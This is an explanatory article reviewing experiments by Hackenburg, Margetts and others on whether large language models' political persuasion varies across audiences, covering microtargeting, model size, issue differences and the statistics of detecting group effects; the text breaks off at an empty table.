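# Does AI political persuasion vary across audiences? The studies of Hackenburg, Margetts and colleagues

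## What it means for persuasion to vary across audiences

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write political arguments that change readers' opinions, and they can write a different one for every reader at very little cost. This revived an older worry about microtargeting, the practice of fitting political messages to people's demographic or political attributes. The practice became notorious after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to target advertisements in the 2016 US presidential election. If a campaign knows a voter's age, party and religion, perhaps a model can write the argument most likely to persuade that voter.

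Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, of the Oxford Internet Institute, worked on three large experiments that bear on the question. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024) found that messages OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote for individual readers were no more persuasive overall than generic ones. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), written with four co-authors, tested whether larger models persuade better. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), published in *Science*, covers conversations, both personalized and not. It is the only one of the three studies conducted by the AI Security Institute, the British government's body for research on the risks of advanced AI.

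### How an experiment measures a persuasive effect

Coppock (2019), in a draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, imagines a left-leaning American whose uncle argues for tougher border security over Thanksgiving dinner. Afterwards she rates her support for border spending at 25 out of 100. If he had stayed home, she would have said 20. The conversation raised her support by 5 points, but nobody could observe this effect because only one of the two dinners takes place.

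A randomized survey experiment gets around the problem by comparing averages. Researchers recruit a large number of people and randomly assign them either to read a persuasive message (the treatment group) or not to (the control group). Everyone then answers the same question about the policy, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Because assignment is random, the two groups would have had nearly the same average opinion without the message. If the control group averages 52 and the treatment group 58, the persuasive effect is 6 percentage points.

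The same subtraction works within any subgroup of the sample. Researchers find the effect on older people by comparing those who read the message with those who did not. Any initial disagreement between older and younger people does not affect the result.

The method cannot measure the effect on a single person. An average effect of 5 points could mean that everyone moved by 5, or that half the readers moved by 10 and the rest did not move. Researchers who study heterogeneity between people, or how the persuasive effect varies from person to person, therefore look at groups they can define in advance, for instance by age or party. They also use "heterogeneity" for variation between issues, messages or models, which causes a good deal of confusion when they don't say which kind they mean.

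### Group differences, tailoring and issues

Whether AI persuasion varies across audiences is really three questions, and each needs its own comparison.

- Do some groups move more than others? Here one compares the persuasive effect on, say, older people with the effect on younger people.
- Does tailoring increase the effect? Here one compares people who received a message fitted to them with people who received the best generic message.
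- Do effects differ by issue? Here one compares messages about different policies, across the whole sample.

The first two are the easiest to confuse. An invented example shows how much they can differ. A campaign has two messages and an audience with equal numbers of younger and older people. The figures are persuasive effects in percentage points.

| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Average of the two |
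|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Older people | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Everyone | 7 | 5 | 6 |

Older people are easier to persuade, moving 6 points more than younger people whichever message the campaign sends. But message 1 works better for both groups, so a campaign that knows everybody's age will send it to everybody, as it would if it didn't know their ages. The overall effect is 7 points either way.

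Now change the numbers.

| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Older people | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Everyone | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The two groups are equally persuadable, since each moves by an average of 6 points across the messages. But tailoring still increases the overall effect. Sending message 1 to the young and message 2 to the old moves both groups by 8 points, a third more than the 6-point overall effect of sending either message to everyone.

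For groups of equal size, the calculation behind both cases is:

gain from tailoring = (average of each group's best effect) − (overall effect of the best single message)

The gain is (4 + 10)/2 − 7 = 0 in the first example and (8 + 8)/2 − 6 = 2 in the second. Adding 20 points to every figure in the older group's row would change neither result. How easily a group is persuaded in general doesn't affect the gain, which depends only on whether different groups have different best messages.

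Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, show that personalization doesn't always help when people respond differently to messages. They describe two hypothetical experiments in which a shop sends each customer one of two text messages. Spending rises with income after message A and falls with income after message B. The rates are the same in both experiments, so the advantage of one message over the other varies between customers by the same amount in both. In one experiment, the messages produce equal spending near the average income, and sending A to richer customers and B to the rest raises average spending from 26.5 to 26.9. In the other, B produces more spending at every customer's income, so personalization yields 31.5, the same as sending B to everyone.

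Their model uses three quantities: how much people differ in their response to a given message, how much the people who respond well to one message also respond well to the others, and how much the messages differ in their average effect. They applied it to two field trials of nudges for flu vaccination, with 22 and 19 different nudges. Choosing a nudge for each person beat the best single nudge by 4% in one trial and 18% in the other. Most of this gap arose because people's responses varied more in the trial with the 18% gain, where the researchers also had more relevant information about each person. In both trials, the most valuable improvement would have been a set of nudges that did not all work on the same people.

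The measured gain from targeting also depends on what targeting is compared with. In the first invented example, a campaign that picks a message at random for each person achieves 6 points on average. A targeting algorithm that learns to send everyone message 1 achieves 7. The extra point comes from using the better message for everyone, though it would be counted as a gain from targeting. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, ran an experiment with five anti-Biden advertisements during the 2020 election and found that targeting did better than choosing an advertisement at random. Some of that gain may have come from finding a better advertisement overall.

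The issue also affects how much a message can persuade. If support for a policy already stands at 95 out of 100, no message can raise it by more than 5 points, so an issue can show a tiny effect because nearly everyone already agrees. This ceiling can also create a difference between subgroups when one starts near the top of the scale and another in the middle. The gain from tailoring may also depend on the issue, because a single argument may be best for everyone on some policies but not on others.

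### Why group differences are hard to detect

An experiment large enough to measure an average effect well is usually too small to compare groups. If *N* people are split evenly between treatment and control, and their answers have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the overall effect (roughly the size of error to expect from chance) is 2σ/√*N*. If the sample is divided into two equal halves, old and young, each half has *N*/2 people, so the standard error of the effect within each half is √2 times as large. The difference between the two effects contains both errors. Because the squares of the standard errors add, the standard error of the difference is √(2 + 2) = 2 times that of the overall effect.

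The difference in effect between the two halves of the sample has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so estimating this difference as precisely as the overall effect takes four times as many participants.

In an experiment with 2,500 people and a standard deviation of 25 points, the overall effect has a standard error of 1 point, and the difference in effect between old and young has a standard error of 2 points. If one group truly moves by 3 points and the other by 5, the average effect of 4 points is four standard errors from zero. The difference of 2 points is only one standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. For an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% threshold, the average effect requires about 1,200 people and the difference nearly 20,000. Unequal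 groups make the difference even harder to detect. If one group makes up only a tenth of the 2,500, the standard error of the difference rises to 3.3 points.

A finding of "no significant difference between groups" is therefore weak evidence that the groups are alike, unless the sample is very large. Conversely, a researcher who checks six unrelated traits at the 5% threshold has about a one in four chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if none exists.

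Tests of tailoring avoid the doubling because they can compare everyone who got a tailored message with everyone who got the generic one. They may still need many people, since the gain from tailoring could be a point or two. The doubling returns when a study tests whether tailoring works better on some groups than on others.

### Earlier evidence from messages written by people

Before language models, the best-known view was that groups hardly differ in how they respond to persuasion. In the published version of *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) argues that partisans on both sides change their views roughly in parallel in response to information. The book brings together 23 randomized experiments, according to a profile of Coppock by EGAP, a political science research network. The typical effect of an opinion piece or a video advertisement is small, about 5 percentage points in the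 2019 draft, and it shrinks to between a third and a half of its original size within ten days.

One of the experiments used a newspaper article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul called for a flat income tax. Coppock and two colleagues gave it to about 1,000 Americans recruited online and, separately, to a sample of policy professionals. Democrats and Republicans in the online control group were more than a point apart on a seven-point scale, and among the professionals the gap was closer to 2.5 points. After reading the article, both parties moved towards the flat tax by between half a point and a full point, but they remained about as far apart as before.

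Coppock separates a strong form of the thesis from a weak one. The strong form says that information has exactly the same effect on everyone. He considers this trivially easy to refute, because a large enough experiment will distinguish an effect of 3 points among Democrats from one of 5 among Republicans. He adds that such differences rarely matter politically. That may be true, but an effect of 5 points is two-thirds larger than one of 3, which matters to anyone who wants to know which groups are more persuadable. The weak form says only that messages do not backfire by moving one group towards their position and another away from it. None of the experiments in the draft showed backfire.

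Other political scientists have questioned the word "parallel". Coppock hosted a discussion of the book and published it as *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023). In it, John Sides wondered whether persuasion still counts as parallel if Democrats move two or three times as far as Republicans. James Druckman asked how common general messages are now that so many are targeted. Eunji Kim pointed out that most political messages carry group cues, which are signals about which party or which sort of people support a policy. Coppock deliberately leaves these cues aside. That omission could matter for AI, because a model told that its reader is a Republican may well use such a cue.

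Campaign advertising shows a pattern similar to Coppock's. According to a summary by the Climate Advocacy Lab, a study of 59 experiments with 34,000 respondents found that the effects of advertisements from the 2016 presidential race varied little by message, audience or setting.

If persuasion were strictly parallel, tailoring would achieve nothing, because the messages would have the same order of persuasiveness in every group. Tailoring can also be useless when persuasion is not strictly parallel. In the first invented example it achieves nothing, even though older people move three times as far as younger ones. Tailoring can still help when persuasion is roughly parallel. In the second example everybody moves in the intended direction, by 4 to 8 points, and tailoring increases the effect by a third.

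In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues looked for that kind of gain. Tappin later co-authored both 2025 papers with Hackenburg and Margetts. *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* (MIT News) describes two phases of the research, both run online in 2022. In the first, more than 23,000 people saw basic information about a policy, either alone or with one of many video advertisements for or against it. The policies were a universal basic income and an immigration bill, the US Citizenship Act of 2021. The researchers used the results to train a statistical model that predicted which advertisement would work best on which people.

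In the second phase, the researchers compared this model with simpler strategies. They assigned more than 5,000 new participants to a control group or to see an advertisement chosen in one of three ways: the one that had performed best overall in the first phase, one picked at random, or one the model picked for them using one to four personal characteristics. Including the best single advertisement made this a proper test of tailoring. Choosing by one characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everybody the best advertisement. Using more characteristics brought no further benefit.

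The 70% is a relative figure, so it would turn an effect of 1 point into 1.7, or one of 5 points into 8.5. The advantage varied substantially between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. Hackenburg and Margetts call the study the most extensive evaluation up to that time and describe the advantage as issue-specific.

Tappin and colleagues chose among finished advertisements, using data from thousands of people on how each one had performed. A language model writing for an individual can produce any message, but when it has only a list of the reader's attributes, it must guess which argument will work. A wrong guess can leave the reader less persuaded than a good generic message would have.

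## The 2024 experiment on messages tailored by GPT-4

Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 this guessing task. They recruited 8,587 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and compared messages that GPT-4 tailored to each reader with untailored ones. GPT-4 wrote all the messages in July 2023, when it was the strongest model available to the public.

### How the experiment worked

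Participants first reported ten things about themselves: age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and how engaged they were in politics. Hackenburg and Margetts chose these partly because campaigns can find such details in voter databases. A web application then randomly assigned each person one of four policy positions. One opposed stronger digital privacy rights, and the others concerned sanctions on China, support for NATO and renewable energy.

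The application also put each person at random into one of four groups.

- The control group (10% of participants) read nothing.
- The generic group (16%) read a message that GPT-4 wrote without any information about them. Hackenburg and Margetts call this the "best message" condition.
- The accurately targeted group (64%) read a message that drew on 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 of their own attributes, which the application picked at random.
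- The falsely targeted group (10%) read a message that drew on the same numbers of attributes, all of them wrong for that person.

GPT-4 wrote each message on the spot, in around 200 words. For the two targeted groups, it was told to use the attributes to choose arguments, tone and style, but never to mention them. For all three groups, it was also told to pass as human, because people tend to think less of a message once they know an AI wrote it. Everyone then answered five questions about the policy.

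The falsely targeted group helps interpret the result. If tailored messages had beaten generic ones, it could have been because the arguments suited their readers, or because GPT-4 writes better for everyone when its prompt describes a particular person. A retired Baptist who reads a message meant for a young atheist would get only the second benefit. GPT-4 worked from the same instructions in both targeted groups, so any difference between them should come from whether the personal details matched the reader.

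Comparing accurate targeting with the generic message shows whether a campaign gains anything by using its data. This comparison is slightly less well controlled, because the instructions for the generic message didn't mention microtargeting.

### Tailored messages did no better than generic ones

The table shows the persuasive effects in percentage points. The bottom row is an average that gives more weight to issues with more precise estimates.

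| | Generic | Accurately targeted | Falsely targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| China sanctions | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| All four | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

Overall, the generic message had the largest effect. Its lead over accurate targeting was not statistically significant (p = 0.226, meaning that chance would produce a gap at least this large about 23% of the time if there were no real difference). Accurate targeting's lead over false targeting was not significant either (p = 0.152), but the generic message's lead over false targeting was (p = 0.016).

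The results look quite different across the four issues. On China sanctions, tailoring made the message about 40% less persuasive than the generic one (p < 0.001). On NATO, it made the message about a third less persuasive, but the evidence is weaker because the p-value was about 0.04 and this was one of four such comparisons. Tailored messages were more persuasive than generic ones only on digital privacy. That difference was not significant, and messages tailored to the wrong details did just as well, so there is no sign that fitting the argument to the reader helped. On renewable energy, no message had much effect. Support was already extremely high, which left little room for an increase.

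In a 2024 University of Oxford news release, *Effectiveness of large language models in political microtargeting assessed in new study*, Margetts said that leaders of big tech firms had made grand claims about microtargeting by models like GPT, and that the research went some way towards challenging them. The research does challenge those claims to some extent, but a non-significant difference between tailored and untailored messages does not show that they are equally persuasive.

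A gap of 1.37 points with a p-value of 0.226 implies a standard error of about 1.1 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from a 3.6-point advantage for generic messages to an advantage of about 0.9 points for tailored ones. Tailoring could have made the messages much less persuasive, but it is unlikely to have added more than about a point on average across these issues. A gain of 70%, the most that Tappin and colleagues found for targeted advertisements, would have been over 4 points.

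The same calculation is less reassuring for single issues. On digital privacy, the interval for the advantage of tailoring runs from about −0.7 to 4 points, so a campaign that cared only about that issue could not rule out a substantial gain.

Giving GPT-4 more information made little measurable difference. Each extra attribute added an estimated 0.13 points, which was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.20), and there was no significant trend on any of the four issues. Messages that used nine attributes were not significantly more persuasive than messages that used one (p = 0.805). However, the margin of error was about 0.2 points per attribute, so going from one attribute to nine could have added as much as 2.6 points.

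The choice of attributes given to GPT-4 also didn't seem to matter. Hackenburg and Margetts compared the effects of messages that used age, party, religion or any other single attribute and found no significant differences, either overall (p = 0.689) or on any issue. They did not test combinations, such as whether age and gender together work better than one would expect from each alone.

### The result for people aged 46 and over

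Hackenburg and Margetts also broke the results down by six traits. They found no significant differences in the effect of microtargeting by gender, education, party, political engagement or religion, but microtargeted messages persuaded people aged 46 or older significantly more than younger people.

The age difference is the study's only positive finding about differences between groups, and it could be a false positive. With six independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶). A standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.008. In the main text, Hackenburg and Margetts don't give the size of the age difference or its p-value, and they mention no correction. They put the breakdowns in an appendix.

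Even if the age difference is real, it may have nothing to do with tailoring, because any message may change older people's views more. Older people's response to the generic message would help to settle this, but Hackenburg and Margetts don't give it in the main text. The answer would help a campaign decide whether to collect data for tailoring its messages to older voters or just send them more messages.

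The five null results call for as much caution as the positive one, because the control group had only about 860 people, or roughly 215 per issue. If answers had a standard deviation of 25 points and a trait divided the sample into equal halves, the effect of tailored messages would have to differ by about 5 points between the halves for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than the average effect of 4.83 points. On a single issue, the difference would have to be about 10 points.

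If tailored messages had moved women by 6 points and men by 4, the experiment would probably not have detected the difference. It provides much stronger evidence that tailoring adds little on average than that these groups respond alike.

### Why tailoring may have failed

Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. One is that this kind of microtargeting doesn't work well, because the best argument for a policy may rest on features that appeal to nearly everyone.

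Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 wrote poor arguments for different groups because it was inaccurate about what they believe. Hackenburg and Margetts cite an evaluation of nine language models across 22 American demographic groups, in which no model accurately reproduced the groups' political opinions.

Or GPT-4's messages may have accurately reflected the typical view of each group but ignored the differences within it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that uses people's ratings of a model's answers, can push a model towards the most common opinion in a group. Democrats disagree about a great deal, so a message written for the typical Democrat could strike many of them as a stereotype.

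The falsely targeted group helps somewhat in choosing between these. If personal attributes had no bearing on what persuades people, falsely targeted messages should have worked as well as correctly targeted ones. That happened on digital privacy. On NATO, however, correctly targeted messages did 4.7 points better than falsely targeted ones (p < 0.001), but still worse than the generic message. GPT-4 seems to have fitted its arguments to the reader there but lost something that mattered more, perhaps because a 200-word message aimed at one sort of reader has to leave out the strongest general arguments. This is a guess from one issue out of four, but it suggests that personal attributes can affect what persuades people even when tailoring to them makes a message less persuasive overall.

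Another limitation was that the sample, though balanced between men and women, leaned liberal and Democratic. Hackenburg and Margetts note that people's prior attitudes may affect how much a message persuades them. They also tested only one model, prompted in one way, and suggest that their result may be a lower bound on what language models can do with personal data.

### A second test with a balanced sample

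Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, got a similar result from a sample with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. They ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration (1,862 people) and one on whether teachers should bring their social and political views into the classroom (1,819 people). GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing position. People who started out neutral got a message arguing for one side or the other.

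Some participants read a generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 wrote using their demographic details, party and ideology. Two other groups had a short persuasive conversation. The control groups read about board games or chatted about them with the model. Argyle and colleagues asked participants the same policy questions before and after the reading or conversation, which made the estimates more precise by removing much of the variation in people's initial views.

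Most of the treatments moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message did not clearly beat the generic one on either issue. Argyle and colleagues calculate that the experiments could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, and they concede that tailoring might have a smaller benefit than that. Still, these results make it unlikely that the liberal lean of the 2024 sample explains why tailoring failed.

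Argyle and colleagues also compared people by their initial opinions. Some groups moved further than others whatever the treatment. For example, GPT-4 was more successful at moving liberals towards a conservative position on education than on immigration. But within each group, no treatment was significantly better than another. They call this "striking homogeneity", which is too strong because the groups were small. Among participants who did not start out neutral, each combination of treatment and initial view contained between 49 and 166 people. With so few people, a difference of several points could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

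Hackenburg and Margetts could not say why some groups were persuaded more than others. GPT-4 may write better arguments for some positions, or people may hold some opinions more firmly than others.

### Demographics or psychology

Both experiments gave GPT-4 mostly basic demographic information. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz criticized the 2024 study for this in a letter to the journal. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) summarize the letter as arguing that GPT-4 did not tailor its messages enough and that it should have been given rich psychological information instead of "simple sociodemographics".

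Hackenburg and Margetts accept the point about weak tailoring, and their own data support it. After reading the message, participants said what sort of person would find it most persuasive. Those who read an accurately tailored message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than those who read a generic one to choose someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. Most participants thought that any of the messages would persuade all sorts of readers. If a tailored message reads much like a generic one, the experiment provides little evidence about what stronger tailoring could do.

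Hackenburg and Margetts reject the other objection. They argue that decades of political science show that party, race, age and gender shape people's political attitudes and the messages they respond to. Campaigns also already have this information, but usually lack personality data. In their reply, Hackenburg and Margetts add that they never concluded that personalization is ineffective, and that they expect other experiments to find an advantage. Their original article had called such a finding only plausible. In an interview a few months earlier, *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), Hackenburg thought it unlikely that more intimate data would help much if basic data did not. He was more hopeful about longer conversations, where a model has more opportunity to use the information it has about a person.

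His doubt about intimate data is reasonable, but neither experiment tested it. A person's values may be a good guide to which argument will work, even if their age is not. Teeny and Matz still hold this view. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) reports that their more recent work suggests demographic information may be too broad to be very useful.

There is some evidence that personalized messages are more persuasive. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to match people's psychological profiles and found that these were significantly more influential than non-personalized messages. The seven sub-studies had 1,788 participants in total, an average of about 255 each.

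Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, looked specifically at political advertising. They focused on openness to experience, a personality trait that is high in people who seek out novelty and low in people who prefer the familiar. They first showed British participants ten real political advertisements from Facebook and asked how persuasive each one was, on a scale from 1 to 5. A language model had scored each advertisement for how well it would appeal to open people. Their measure of mismatch was

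mismatch = |openness of the person − openness score of the advertisement|

with both quantities in standard deviations from their average. The larger the mismatch, the less persuasive people found the advertisement. The coefficient was −0.07 in a first study of 440 people and −0.08 in a second of about 800.

Simchon and colleagues then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite advertisements in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. About 800 people rated the advertisements from each model. With ChatGPT the coefficient was −0.03, small but statistically significant. They point out that small effects can matter in a close election. In a simulation based on their results, removing a typical mismatch moved about 2,500 more people out of every 100,000 past the midpoint of the persuasiveness scale.

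Participants rated how persuasive the advertisements seemed, but nobody measured whether their opinions changed, so the 2,500 figure is not a count of people who changed their minds. Simchon and colleagues defend the measure with a meta-analysis in which such ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, which still leaves most of the variation in attitudes unexplained.

The ChatGPT study also did not compare tailored messages with a generic one, which is the comparison that matters most to a campaign. Participants saw either the version for open people or the version for less open people. The result therefore resembles the difference between accurate and false targeting in the 2024 experiment, and Hackenburg and Margetts found such a difference on NATO too. A message that suits its reader can persuade more than a mismatched one and still persuade less than a good generic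 message.

Simchon and colleagues answer one of Hackenburg and Margetts's practical arguments. Campaigns might be able to infer people's personality scores even if they don't keep them in their databases. Simchon and colleagues cite research in which a computer with access to 300 of a person's Facebook likes judged that person's personality more accurately than their spouse did.

GPT-3's advertisements did less well than ChatGPT's, with a coefficient of −0.01 that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). This may be partly because GPT-3 barely followed its instructions. Its versions for open and less open people differed by only 0.07 standard deviations in their openness scores, compared with 0.51 for ChatGPT, although participants saw only the ten pairs from each model that differed most. The gap between the models might mean that more capable models are better at tailoring, or it might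 come from the prompts, since only ChatGPT's also asked for the advertisement to be slightly more persuasive to its intended readers.

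## The 2025 study of model size

More capable models may be better at tailoring messages than GPT-4 was. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested the simpler question of whether larger models write more persuasive messages when given no information about the reader. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

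### The design

Hackenburg and colleagues compared 24 models. Twenty-two were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The other two were leading commercial models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Neither company publishes its models' sizes, so the researchers assumed a deliberately low 300 billion parameters for each. Assuming a trillion or more gave similar results.

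Companies differ in how they train their models to follow instructions, and a larger model might persuade better only because its maker did this training more carefully. To rule that out, the researchers trained the raw versions of all 22 open models on the same 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. In a pilot with 2,325 people, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained this way did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from Meta's own instruction-trained version.

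Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten policy positions, 720 in total. Some positions lean left, such as abolishing the electoral college, and others lean right, such as work requirements for Medicaid. The researchers picked issues on which earlier research had found moderate average opinions among both Democrats and Republicans. This avoided a ceiling effect like the one on renewable energy in the 2024 experiment.

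In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults took part through Prolific. Each was randomly assigned one of the ten positions. Then 75% read a message written by AI, 5% read one written by a person, and 20% read no message. Everyone answered four questions about the policy, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 100.

### How much size adds

The main result is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If *N* is a model's number of parameters and ln is the natural logarithm,

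persuasive effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × (ln *N* − average of ln *N* across the models)

A model of average size on this scale moved opinion by 5.77 points. Doubling the number of parameters adds 1.26 × ln 2, or about 0.9 points, and multiplying it by ten adds 1.26 × ln 10, or about 2.9 points. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters therefore adds as many points as going from 70 to 140 billion, though the second increase takes ten times as many extra parameters. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 0.65 to 1.87, so a tenfold increase could add between 1.5 and 4.3 points.

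Hackenburg and colleagues describe the largest models as only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. That description is hard to reconcile with the formula, since 2.9 points is half the average effect. It fits the direct comparisons better. Neither commercial model was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers. But only about 350 people read Qwen1.5-7B's messages, so if answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, a gap of less than about 3 points would not have been significant.

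The evidence for a ceiling comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. They fitted five curves to the data, and one that levels off fit best. If it holds, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion would be 1.25 points more persuasive. Under a power law, which keeps rising, the gain would be up to 5 points. The data only mildly favour the flatter curve. When the researchers left out each model in turn and predicted its result from the others, the typical error was 1.40 points for the flatter curve, 1.47 for a straight line and 1.51 for the power law.

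These estimates apply to single messages from models not trained specifically to persuade. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* reports that in conversations, too, size mattered less than post-training and prompting.

### Why larger models did better

Hackenburg and colleagues looked for features of the messages that might explain why larger models would persuade better. Task completion, a score from 0 to 3, predicted how persuasive a model was. A message earned one point for being legible, one for being on topic and one for arguing the right side. Message length, emotional language, moral language, readability and variety of vocabulary did not significantly predict persuasiveness.

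Models with an average score of 2 or less had no estimated persuasive effect, and the effect rose steeply between scores of 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher, and once the researchers adjusted for the score, the advantage of size shrank towards zero and was no longer significant. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect scores. If size helps only by making messages coherent and relevant, making models even larger would not make them more persuasive.

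In their 2024 preprint, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues wrote that model size appears to increase persuasiveness only to the extent that it improves task completion. In the published version, they call task completion a "potential mediator" and say that the inference should be treated as tentative. They give good reasons for this caution. The analysis was exploratory, and nobody randomly assigned models a size or a task completion score, so the score may only correlate with some other quality that makes models persuasive.

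The score is also very coarse. A dull but competent essay and a brilliant one both get 3 out of 3, so a model with a perfect score might still be able to produce better arguments.

### Differences between issues

The average effect varied across the ten issues with a standard deviation of 2.32 points, so a model of average size would move opinion by between about 1 and 10 points on most issues (5.77 ± 2 × 2.32). In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report a relatively small effect for affirmative action and a much larger one for veterans' healthcare. They suggest that people are easier to persuade on issues that get less attention.

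The gain from model size also varied by issue, with a standard deviation of 0.87 around the average slope of 1.26. By the same calculation, a tenfold increase in size could add nearly 7 points on some issues and nothing on others. The preprint suggests that this variation may matter less than it appears to, because the proportional gain may be the same across issues. For example, a doubling in size might add 1 point on an issue with a large average effect and half a point on one with a small effect. Size would then have to add more points on issues where people are easier to persuade. The estimated correlation between an issue's average effect and its gain from size is 0.35, but the 95% interval runs from −0.43 to 0.86, so ten issues are too few to tell whether the two rise together.

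These differences are between issues, not between people. Random assignment gave every issue a similar mix of participants, so the differences can't come from some issues having more persuadable readers. They may still depend on the makeup of the whole sample. For example, the messages on affirmative action argued against it, and a sample with more conservatives might have responded to them differently.

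Persuasiveness varied even more between individual messages than between issues, with a standard deviation of 3.42 points after allowing for the issue and the model. Some of that variation must come from small models that produced off-topic messages. Even so, using a message one standard deviation better than average would increase persuasion more than making the model ten times larger, and a campaign could look for such a message without knowing anything about its readers. Hackenburg and Margetts found no comparable gain from tailoring messages to readers.

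### The lopsided sample

Participants reported their age, gender, education, ideology and party, and answered three political knowledge questions. Neither version's main text reports persuasive effects by group. Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for party, ideology and knowledge only to make the overall estimates more precise. Adjusting for party does not show whether Democrats changed their views more than Republicans.

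The experiment was large enough to test whether persuasion varied across audiences. About 19,500 people read AI messages and 5,200 were in the control group. Again assuming a standard deviation of 25, a sample of this size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 2.2 points in the persuasive effect between two equal halves of the sample. In the 2024 experiment, the difference would have had to be about 5 points for the same chance of detection. The data are public, so other researchers could make the comparison.

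The sample contained too many liberals, Democrats and women, so differences between groups could affect the main result. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that if these people are especially receptive, the study would most likely overestimate every effect by the same amount, which wouldn't change the shape of the curve relating model size to persuasion. They add that experiments on samples like theirs usually give similar results to experiments on nationally representative ones.

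The first argument supports the curve only if the difference between groups is about the same for every model. Suppose a hypothetical sample is 70% liberal and 30% conservative. If every model, large or small, moves liberals 5 points further than conservatives, the sample's average effect is 1 point higher than in an evenly split population, but the slope is the same. If each unit of ln *N* instead adds 1.5 points among liberals and 0.5 among conservatives, the slope is 1.2 in the sample but would be 1.0 in an evenly split population.

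Some evidence suggests that the groups do differ. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) tested messages written by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in late 2022. In an exploratory analysis of two experiments, one on a smoking ban and one on an assault weapons ban, the AI messages moved strong Democrats about 5 points further than strong Republicans, a large gap given that the average effects were 2 to 4 points. Messages written by people showed a similar gap of about 4 points.

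Hackenburg and colleagues' argument depends on the gap being similar for AI and human writers. Another result from Bai and colleagues is less helpful to that argument. The AI messages worked better on people who already supported the policy, but the human messages did not, although the two confidence intervals overlap slightly. Also, if Democrats moved further because gun control is a Democratic cause, a Democratic sample would inflate the effects of left-leaning messages and deflate those of right-leaning ones, rather than inflate every effect equally.

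### Newer models compared with campaign advertisements

All 24 models are now more than two years old. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer ones from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The models held short conversations about a $15 federal minimum wage and in-state college tuition for immigrants who are in the country illegally. The main results are changes, in percentage points, in the share of people who take the model's side, so they can't be compared with movements on a 0–100 opinion scale.

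In the first experiment, in August 2025, the models raised support for in-state tuition by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9. The second comparison is weaker because a technical fault blanked out the video, so Chen and colleagues had to adapt an estimate from an earlier study. A conversation also takes more attention than a video of less than a minute.

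The second experiment, in November 2025, casts some doubt on the idea that persuasiveness stops increasing once a model is coherent and on topic. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 16.7% of people and Grok 4 moved 10.7%, though both can surely write coherently and on topic. The ranking also changed with the instructions. An instruction to lead with facts and evidence cut GPT-5's overall effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 17.4 to 20.3.

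Chen and colleagues recorded participants' age, gender, race, party and ideology but do not report effects separately for these groups. They do report separate effects for people who initially supported a policy and people who initially opposed it. In the second experiment, the model always argued against the participant's initial view. The table shows the percentage points by which each model increased the share of people on its side.

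| | Tuition: opponents | Tuition: supporters | Minimum wage: opponents | Minimum wage: supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
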